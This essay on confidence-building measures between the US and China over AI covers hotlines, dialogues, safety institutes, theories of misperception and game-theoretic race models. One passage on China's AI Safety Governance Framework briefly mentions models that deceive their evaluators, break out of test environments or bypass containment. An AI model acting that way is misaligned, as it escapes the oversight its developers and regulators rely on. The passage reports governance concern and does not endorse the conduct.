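# Confidence-building measures in international AI governance

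## Confidence-building measures and the bodies involved

On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that a new US-China dialogue on advanced AI would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release and to open a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The plan does not limit what either country may build.

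Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are diplomatic tools that can help rival states understand each other. Governments sometimes hold false beliefs about what a rival has or wants, which political scientists call misperceptions, and act on them. The problem grows through what they call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Some CBMs consist of notices, rules or telephone lines. Others put people from the rival states in direct contact through regular exchanges, joint visits and the posting of staff.

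### How they differ from arms control

The standard United Nations definition of confidence-building measures (CBMs) is broad, covering planned procedures that avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. Puscas quotes it in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre distinguish CBMs more sharply from arms control, under which states agree to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. A CBM does not require states to give up weapons and is usually a voluntary step, such as a notification, an observer's visit or a meeting, that makes a state's conduct easier for others to interpret.

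The US-China plan fits that description. The defence commentary site War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the proposed dialogue and incident channel would not restrain innovation or shift the balance of AI power, and that they include no enforcement or verification (technical or on-site checks that a state is keeping a commitment).

CBMs typically set no limits and involve little verification, but neither feature is part of the definition. Puscas treats constraints as a class of CBM, and the 1999 version of Europe's Vienna Document restricted how often states could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. Its predecessor, the Stockholm Document of 1986, had provisions for verification. Some of Horowitz and Scharre's own suggestions, such as areas closed to autonomous weapons, are also limits.

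*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) argues that states dislike revealing their capabilities and are even less willing to limit them without a guarantee from their rivals. The paper is the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Voluntary measures take less bargaining than binding ones, and governments can amend or drop them as the technology changes.

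States can also abandon a confidence-building measure (CBM) when they don't want to reveal what they are doing. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces that the Vienna Document calls for. Neglect also weakens CBMs, though less visibly. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submit forms about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but Puscas reports that submissions have been sparse and inconsistent. Some errors come from understaffed offices or poor coordination between agencies, but an inaccurate form can still raise the doubts that the forms are meant to settle. CBMs also will not stop a fight that the parties are determined to have. India and China had border agreements in place when their troops clashed in the Himalayas in 2020, though Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably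 kept the death toll down, since both sides mostly followed a norm against using firearms.

Modern confidence-building measures grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link between their leaders for use in emergencies. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntary notification and observation of major military activities. The Stockholm Document followed in 1986. The Vienna Document of 1990, last revised in 2011, added on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 the United States and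 Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

### Three forms of contact, and two things to learn

A regular exchange is a scheduled, repeated meeting between officials or technical staff that goes ahead whether or not there is a crisis. In a joint visit, one side's staff make a short trip, agreed in advance, to the other's facilities, and the other side usually visits in return. In a secondment, a person works inside another organisation for months or years while still employed by their own.

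A government can be right about a rival's capabilities, meaning what its models, chips and engineers can do, and badly wrong about its intentions, meaning what its leaders plan to do with them and what would change their minds. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, written by an organiser of a crisis simulation in the 2010s, gives an example from that exercise. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting the Chinese team to relax. The Chinese participants instead became alarmed, because they thought the carrier was now harder to hit and ideally placed to launch combat operations. Both teams knew where the ship was and what it could do. Better data on the carrier would not have corrected the misunderstanding, but a conversation about why it had moved might have. One exercise, recalled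 years later, cannot show how common such errors are, but it does show that they can occur even when both sides have the facts about the hardware.

Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, separates capability-based confidence-building measures, such as data exchange and verification agreements, from behaviour-based ones, such as crisis hotlines and structured dialogues. Capability-based measures are harder to apply to AI. Inspectors and satellites can count tanks, but the presence, maturity and purpose of an AI system are hard to assess from outside, even when it sits inside a physical machine. Romansky therefore argues that behaviour-based measures can be useful without any verification. That seems right where neither side gains much by lying, but it is less convincing for a country's most advanced unreleased models, where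 the gain from lying may be large.

Behaviour is only indirect evidence of intention. A visitor to a testing institute can see how many people work there and what equipment they have, which shows the institute's capability. The visitor must infer intention from how candid the hosts are, or from whether the institute actually has the procedures that officials described in a meeting.

### Who takes part

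Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1. Foreign and defence ministries usually run them, though this is less clear-cut for AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Before the two leaders met again in September, American officials proposed using such a dialogue to give notice of AI-related security incidents, at a meeting between US Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng. Who attends a dialogue affects what the participants can learn from it. At the first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

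Most of the technical expertise is in AI safety bodies, a newer set of government institutes and government-backed organisations that test advanced AI or study its risks. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise security threats. The US Commerce Department similarly turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, keeping it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI works with developers under voluntary agreements and tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its remit also includes evaluating adversaries' AI systems, which would make hosting Chinese visitors awkward.

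Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. China is not a member. The nearest Chinese counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing organisations, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a government department, and it gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to. It is much less clear how far the association can commit government ministries than it is for the British and American institutes.

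Most developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) are private companies, so Shoker and colleagues conclude that many CBMs will have to include them. A contact programme limited to officials would leave out the developers of the most capable systems. Published material does not make up for their absence. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year.

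Private experts have so far conducted much of the dialogue. Track 2 talks involve only them, and Track 1.5 talks mix them with officials. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's tally of 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) credits it with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. Horowitz and Scharre explain that such talks are low-risk because they commit governments to nothing, which also limits what they can achieve. They add that some participants may later take government jobs and bring what they learned with them.

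### Proposals for AI since 2021

Four sets of proposals have shaped the discussion of CBMs for AI, and they differ in how far they depend on people meeting.

| Source | Contact between people | Notices, codes and technical tools |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2021 | Track 2 dialogues; military-to-military talks; shared civilian research on AI safety | Code of conduct; openness about testing; an incidents agreement, markings and off-limits areas for autonomous systems; human control of nuclear launch |
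| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | Joint red teaming; table-top exercises | Hotlines; incident sharing; system cards; watermarks; sharing of datasets and evaluations |
| Puscas, 2024 | Track 2 exchanges; working-level talks between national experts; military-to-military dialogues | National AI strategies; information on legal reviews of weapons; published testing practices; code of conduct for autonomous weapons |
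| Romansky, 2025 | Meetings that bring in states, experts and companies; exchange of practices | Risk tiers, documentation duties and an oversight body, on the model of the EU's AI Act |

Horowitz and Scharre's main worry about military AI was that fear of a rival would push armed forces to field systems before testing them properly. They suggested shared civilian research on AI safety, an idea drawn from the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission, on which American and Soviet scientists cooperated. They also raise an objection that applies to every technical exchange. Knowledge about making AI reliable is general-purpose, so helping a rival test its systems better may help it field better weapons. They say governments have to weigh whether that is worse than a rival with accident-prone weapons. CNAS (2023) later urged Washington to negotiate confidence-building measures on military AI with China.

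The list from the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop leaned towards documents and communication channels, but it also included direct contact between people. A system card is a developer's account of what a model is for, where it fails and what testing found. Outsiders often cannot check one, and a rival that writes one has motives to exaggerate or understate. Shoker and colleagues therefore want cards backed by collaborative red teaming, in which people from different organisations attack a model together to find its faults. They also see a role for contact in making hotlines work, a concern that follows the Chinese military's refusal of an American call in February 2023. A hotline may be useless unless both ends share a view of the risks, and joint exercises are one way to reach that view. If they are right, some of the technical tools will work only if there is also contact between the people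 involved.

Governments seem to prefer dialogue to new institutions. In May 2024 UNIDIR asked delegates from every UN regional group to score possible confidence-building measures from 1 to 4. Track 2 exchanges between scientists got 3.5 for political acceptability and 3.2 for likely impact, and regular military-to-military dialogues got 3.4 and 3.5. A new international forum on AI safety got 2.8 for acceptability, and a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI got 2.5. But the scores did not commit governments to anything, and the published averages do not show how the United States or China voted.

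Romansky's paper relies most on rules. It treats the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk, as a model for military governance. It also lists eight international initiatives on military AI and regards their "mere existence" as a kind of behaviour-based CBM. That is generous, because participants in a large conference can agree on vocabulary but learn little about any one rival's programme.

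The newest proposals strongly favour rules and communication channels. In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue who had been meeting for years published recommendations. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, they called for red lines around nuclear command systems, a common definition of "meaningful human control" and a hotline for AI-related military incidents.

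Neither the workshop's list nor UNIDIR's list for AI explicitly includes joint visits or secondments. In other fields, the UN's repository of military CBMs includes exchanges of personnel, and a UN expert group on outer space proposed in 2013 that states invite foreign experts to launch sites and flight control centres. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, however, because in 2011 its parties deleted a measure that promoted contacts between scientists, including exchanges for joint research.

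## How governments misread each other's AI programmes

Whether meetings, visits and postings can help depends on why governments misjudge each other. The best-known account comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders misjudge other states in predictable ways. He listed the main patterns in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and developed them in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

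### Errors of judgement

Jervis argues that decision-makers fit new information into beliefs they already hold. As a simpler example of this tendency, he cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. Viewers found these cards harder to recognise than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. Once someone had partly confirmed a wrong guess, almost nothing could change it. Jervis adds that existing beliefs have the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous and the person is confident.

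Evidence about a rival's AI policy is often ambiguous. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown for the sake of safety. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". When Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the essay two days later, a spokesman replied that talk of threats, confrontation and "vicious competition" could only set back international efforts to govern AI. An American who already believes that China is racing for dominance could read this as a refusal to slow down, while someone who thinks Beijing mainly fears being held back could read it as a complaint about how Amodei described China. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that it was a response to the framing, not a position on any particular way of slowing down. That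 seems the better reading, but the spokesman's reply does not rule out the other.

Jervis thought that clinging to a belief could be rational. A scientist who dropped a good theory at every odd measurement would make no progress, although the astronomer Lalande ignored observations in 1795 that could have led him to discover Neptune. Governments also have to allow for deception, which gives them a reason to discount reassuring evidence. Still, Jervis thought that leaders err more often by holding a view too long than by giving it up too easily. If so, one friendly visit will probably not change many minds, because a suspicious government can treat the friendliness as deception.

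Another of Jervis's hypotheses is that governments see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. An episode from the spring of 2026 shows how dangerous that could be. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, citing four people familiar with the episode, that during the war with Iran the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command fed a chatbot a mixture of classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI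 again to turn the result into a report, which then spread through the military. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the source.

The account rests on anonymous sources, one of whom told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story, and an official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. If the sources are right, China would have seen American forces board one of its ships during a war, and would have had little reason to suspect that the operation began with one analyst and a chatbot. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs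 how the US military and intelligence agencies use AI. From abroad, though, a strategy that promises "American military AI dominance" looks like a single coordinated programme.

American officials face the same problem when they look at China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) examined MizarVision, a Chinese company that boasts on its website of having "exposed" the refuelling patterns of US aircraft carrier groups. The company does not list its clients publicly, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is advertising itself or working for the state. When American agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of copying US models, they added that this probably happened with "Chinese government awareness", which could mean anything from ordering the copying to ignoring it. Readers who expect a unified rival will tend to assume the government ordered it, and they may be right, since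 Jervis describes only a tendency.

Contact through official channels can even make misreading worse. Jervis suggested that governments tend to mistake the views of a rival's foreign ministry, which supplies most of their information, for those of the whole government. An American who learned about Chinese AI policy only from Chinese diplomats could get a clear but misleading picture.

Jervis also argued that governments which are not trying to hide their intentions assume that others can see them accurately. A government that knows its own aims are peaceful may then conclude that a rival's alarm is feigned or a cover for aggression. One example is the American writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 call for the United States to compete hard for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued partly that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could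 use some of its advantage to make the technology safe. Under his plan, Washington would then use its strength to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he seemed to assume the United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting this regime or disarm and overthrow China's government without unacceptable harm. Chinese officials would have good reason to feel threatened by a lead that an American could sincerely regard as a safety margin.

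### Reasons to hide and to exaggerate

Better judgement would not remove every false belief, because governments often want to mislead their rivals. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly, so both sides should prefer a settlement. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, both know A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each of them 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

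Now suppose that A has secretly built an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 90%. A will no longer accept less than 80, while B, which still believes the old figure, will not concede more than 70. If B knew the truth, it would concede far more than 80, so a peaceful deal exists, but the two sides can't find it. If A tells B about the system, B may not believe A, because B knows that A would have a motive to claim such a system even if it had none, in order to get a better deal. Proof might help B prepare a defence, which would reduce A's advantage. Fearon argues that war can come from private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it, and that ordinary diplomacy may not be enough to resolve this.

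Boasts and denials about AI therefore carry little information. President Trump has insisted that "we are leading China, and all others", and he would have reason to say so whether the lead was long or short. A government that is behind might exaggerate its progress to discourage pressure, or play it down so that its rival relaxes. Fearon also criticises explanations that stop at the security dilemma. If one state's precautions frighten another into attacking when neither wanted war, he asks why they could not have cleared up the mistake by signalling and bargaining. The habits of mind Jervis describes are part of the answer and the incentive to mislead is another, so a programme of contact would have to deal with both.

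### What is different about AI

AI makes it harder for governments to judge each other's intentions, partly because it is a general-purpose technology. Armed forces can use it for choosing targets, command and control, and routine office work, as War on the Rocks points out. A government may therefore know that a rival's military has bought a model without knowing which of these uses the rival intends.

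AI capability is also hard to assess from outside, as Romansky argued, and Rendall and colleagues add that the available measurements are imprecise and often inaccurate. Rivals can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, and both may think they would win a war, as in Fearon's account. Jervis, though not writing about computers, observed that a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can make the same pattern on the retina of someone looking with one eye. A satellite image of a data centre is similarly ambiguous, because the building may be serving ordinary customers or training the country's most advanced model.

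Private companies build most of the leading AI systems and may know more about them than their governments do. Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms and can require security assessments before a public launch, but that current rules do not give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model. Amodei has proposed such access in the United States, but regulations there do not yet require it. An official from either country could therefore describe the national programme honestly and still be wrong about an unreleased model.

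Companies can also shape what a government believes about its rival. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the American lobbying that cites the threat from China comes from the technology industry. They compare it with past cases in which groups that had privileged information and something to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. Officials therefore have reason to want their own sources of information, though the comparison does not show that the companies are wrong about China.

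Rapid change adds to the difficulty because a correct judgement about who is ahead can soon be out of date. Forecasts have moved quickly too. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect it within a decade. Rivals with different forecasts will interpret the same investment differently. A government that thinks superintelligence is close may see a huge new computing cluster as a bid for permanent dominance, while one that regards superintelligence as science fiction may see it as ordinary industrial policy. Officials from the two countries could argue about the cluster without noticing that their disagreement is about the forecast.

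### What Washington and Beijing believe

American leaders have described AI as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

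China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But in a 2021 position paper on regulating military AI, the Chinese government acknowledged that the technology could contribute to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage trust between states, according to War on the Rocks. The paper was written for foreign readers, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders think, but it shows that Beijing officially recognised misreading as a danger several years before the present talks.

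Beijing also has a fairly settled view of American motives. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that China sees a "zero sum" mindset in Washington as the main problem, because the United States hopes to widen its lead. That helps explain why Beijing objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up, such as those in Amodei's essay. Zhao notes that the essay combined a slower pace of development with blocks on chip sales to China, curbs on the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, and protection against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If China adopted the whole package, it would be agreeing to stay behind, so Chinese officials who see the proposal as partly competitive are right.

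China does care about AI safety, and Americans would be wrong to conclude otherwise from these objections. But the two governments mean different things by the term. Chinese officials worry about international security, as Americans do, but also about the security of the government and the Communist Party. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, and deal with things like managing content and labelling AI-generated material. Some of this has little to do with what American researchers usually call AI safety. However, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released by a national technical committee, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. On 1 September 2026 China's cyberspace regulator also called for vigilance about advanced models bypassing the controlled environments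 meant to contain them.

The framework is only guidance, so a sceptical American can dismiss it as mere words. A sceptical Chinese official can say the same about American proposals for independent evaluators, which are not law either. Technical staff from the two countries could ask each other which tests they actually run and what they do when a model fails. Their answers would be better evidence of how seriously each side takes the risks than either government's published principles.

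Rendall and colleagues doubt the American picture of an AI race with China. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a Chinese race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans act on that story.

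Rendall and colleagues' argument is plausible but far from conclusive. It relies on public statements and visible policy, and a government with a secret programme would have reason to make both reassuring. The paper also argues openly against racing. Still, those who say China is racing have to explain why the signs are so faint. Fearon's reasoning does not help them, because a state's motive to hide a programme is not evidence that it has one. Chinese officials may similarly be overestimating how single-minded Washington is. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently raced either. Washington does talk of "dominance", but a Chinese analyst who relied on that talk alone would not have predicted those sales.

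### When the hostile reading is right

Jervis's 1968 article partly criticises people who thought that wars come from misunderstanding, a view often associated with Jervis himself. Writers such as the psychologist Charles Osgood thought that the Cold War was a spiral in which each side mistook the other's fear for aggression. Jervis objected that they had largely assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was content with the status quo. If it was expansionist, Western suspicion was sensible. He thought that these writers and the supporters of deterrence disagreed about Soviet intentions, not about theories of how states behave.

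Winston Churchill was right about Hitler in the 1930s and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis did not think that Churchill was more open-minded. Both men fitted each German action into what they already believed. Careful reasoning therefore does not guarantee a correct answer, and someone biased against a rival can still be right about it. Similarly, showing that American officials were primed to see China as racing to develop AI would not show that they were wrong.

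Some conflicts would remain even if both sides understood each other perfectly. The American and Chinese governments each want their own companies to lead, and more talks cannot satisfy both. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that a channel for reporting AI incidents would do little to reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage and "the security concerns aren't going away either".

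Fearon also argued that two states may know everything about each other's strength and still fail to agree, because one of them would later have a reason to break the agreement and nobody could stop it. He called this a commitment problem, and thought it explained preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows too strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence and treats it as a bigger danger than private information. If one country is about to gain a decisive lead and promises not to abuse it, its leaders may be sincere, but the rival cannot hold them to the promise once they have the power to ignore it. Knowing those leaders personally would not help much, particularly as others may replace them.

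It is not clear how dangerous this is in practice. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that either country would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless work in data centres. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they think a visible surge in a rival's AI progress could make leaders more willing to take such risks.

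Misreading can also delay a war that accurate beliefs would have brought on sooner. According to student notes archived at Wikisum, Jervis (1988) thought that the Second World War would still have happened if leaders had judged each other correctly, and that Britain and France would have entered it earlier. Better information about a rival's AI programme could similarly intensify competition. If American or Chinese visitors correctly concluded that the other side was racing for dominance, their own government would probably race harder.

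## When better information lowers the danger

Learning the truth about a rival can make a government more or less careful. Game theorists have worked out some of the conditions for each, using models in which two sides race to build a dangerous technology. But contact can have either effect only if it changes what a government believes, and one meeting may barely do that.

### How much a friendly gesture proves

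Suppose an American official thinks Beijing is equally likely to want only security or to exploit any American restraint. (A Chinese official could reason the same way about Washington.) Beijing makes a friendly gesture, such as hosting a warm and well-organised meeting. The official guesses that 80% of security-seeking governments would do this. So would 60% of exploitative ones, because hospitality is easy to offer and a government with bad plans has reason to look harmless.

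Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much the official's estimate should change. Among 100 such rivals, 40 of the 50 security-seekers and 30 of the 50 exploiters would make the gesture. Security-seekers are therefore 40 of the 70 who make it, so the meeting should raise the official's confidence that the rival is a security-seeker from 50% to 57%.

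Now suppose the gesture is harder, so that 60% of security-seekers would make it but only 10% of exploiters. That gives 30 security-seekers and 5 exploiters, and the official's belief rises to 86%. Fewer security-seekers make this gesture, but it is much better evidence because exploiters rarely make it.

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance around this idea. He defines a trustworthy state as one that would rather return cooperation than take advantage of it. It can show this through costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile intentions would be unlikely to take. These signals must be more costly for a hostile state than for a trustworthy one. A state banquet is expensive for every host, so it proves little. Letting foreign visitors choose which parts of a laboratory to inspect might embarrass an honest host but ruin a dishonest one's plan.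 But a gesture so costly that sincere governments also refuse it will reassure nobody.

Governments can also learn from refusals. If Beijing had not made the easy gesture, the official's belief should have fallen to 33%, a bigger change than the rise to 57%. A government learns little from a routine courtesy but more when it stops, which may be one reason to hold meetings on a fixed schedule.

Many polite meetings may not add up to one difficult gesture, because they are not independent evidence. An exploiter that has decided to be polite will be polite every time, so the tenth meeting may add almost nothing to the ninth. If the meetings were independent, it would take six or seven to match the single difficult gesture.

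The official's initial belief also matters. An official who sees a 10% chance that Beijing wants only security should move to 13% after the easy gesture and 40% after the hard one. Even after strong evidence, an official who starts there and has none of the biases Jervis described will still think Beijing is probably an exploiter.

### How enmity makes a race dangerous

Whether a government's new belief makes anyone safer depends on how the government acts on it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) offers a simple model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster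 for everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of enmity of 0.4, at which a firm finds a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

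Take two teams that know everything about each other, with the leader ahead in capability by a gap Δ. Armstrong and colleagues state that the leader's safety will be Δ/e, or 1 if that comes to more than 1. The reasoning behind this runs through the laggard's choice:

- If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be just under s − Δ.
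- If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s.
- It therefore holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e. The laggard chooses (1 − e)Δ/e, which leaves it just behind, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same two expressions as a limiting case of a more general model.

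With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The derivation uses only the laggard's enmity, so the leader's choice depends on how hostile it believes the laggard to be. Suppose it wrongly believes that the laggard's enmity is 1. It will cut its safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster will rise to 70%. The extra 30 points buy the leader nothing, because this laggard would have held back anyway. (Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and let everyone know it, so a leader that misreads its rival is an extension of their model.)

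That is the best case for contact that reveals intentions. When a leader wrongly trusts its rival, learning the truth can change who wins without lowering the danger. If the laggard's enmity is 1 but the leader believes it is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the laggard wins with safety just under 0.3, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If the leader had known the truth, it would have chosen 0.3 and won, and the chance of disaster would still have been 70%.

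### When knowing more raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous, which they called "the curse of too much information". They compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

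| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest here, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little on average from cutting corners. Governments can't go back to that state. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but today's leading developers know far more about their own capabilities.

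For contact, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, which show that publishing capabilities can raise or lower the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but it can win only if its rival is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. Once everyone's capability is public, a strong team will also take risks if its rival is close behind, and that happens more often. The paper's conclusion that more information raises the danger therefore goes further than its results support. When enmity is moderate and capabilities vary little, as in the third row, publishing them lowers the risk.

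Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score always wins. In the later model, a lead only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. Team 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is decisiveness. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the lead is team 1's score minus team 2's. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

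This matters because a close rival tempts a state to cut corners only if a small lead is worth having. When luck plays a large part, two states that discover they are level gain little from skimping on safety, while a state that discovers it is far behind may stop competing. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Nobody can measure m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the technology matures, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly how long a bomb would take, and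 spending rose sharply.

The paper's historical cases are suggestive but weaker than its mathematics. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They contrast this with the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed Washington that it was closely matched and a little behind, and set off the space race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and provoked no race.

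However, these cases are mostly about how much each country built, while the model is about how carefully it built. The paper cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail, but it adds in a note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost. Correcting a belief about a rival doesn't automatically slow a programme already under way.

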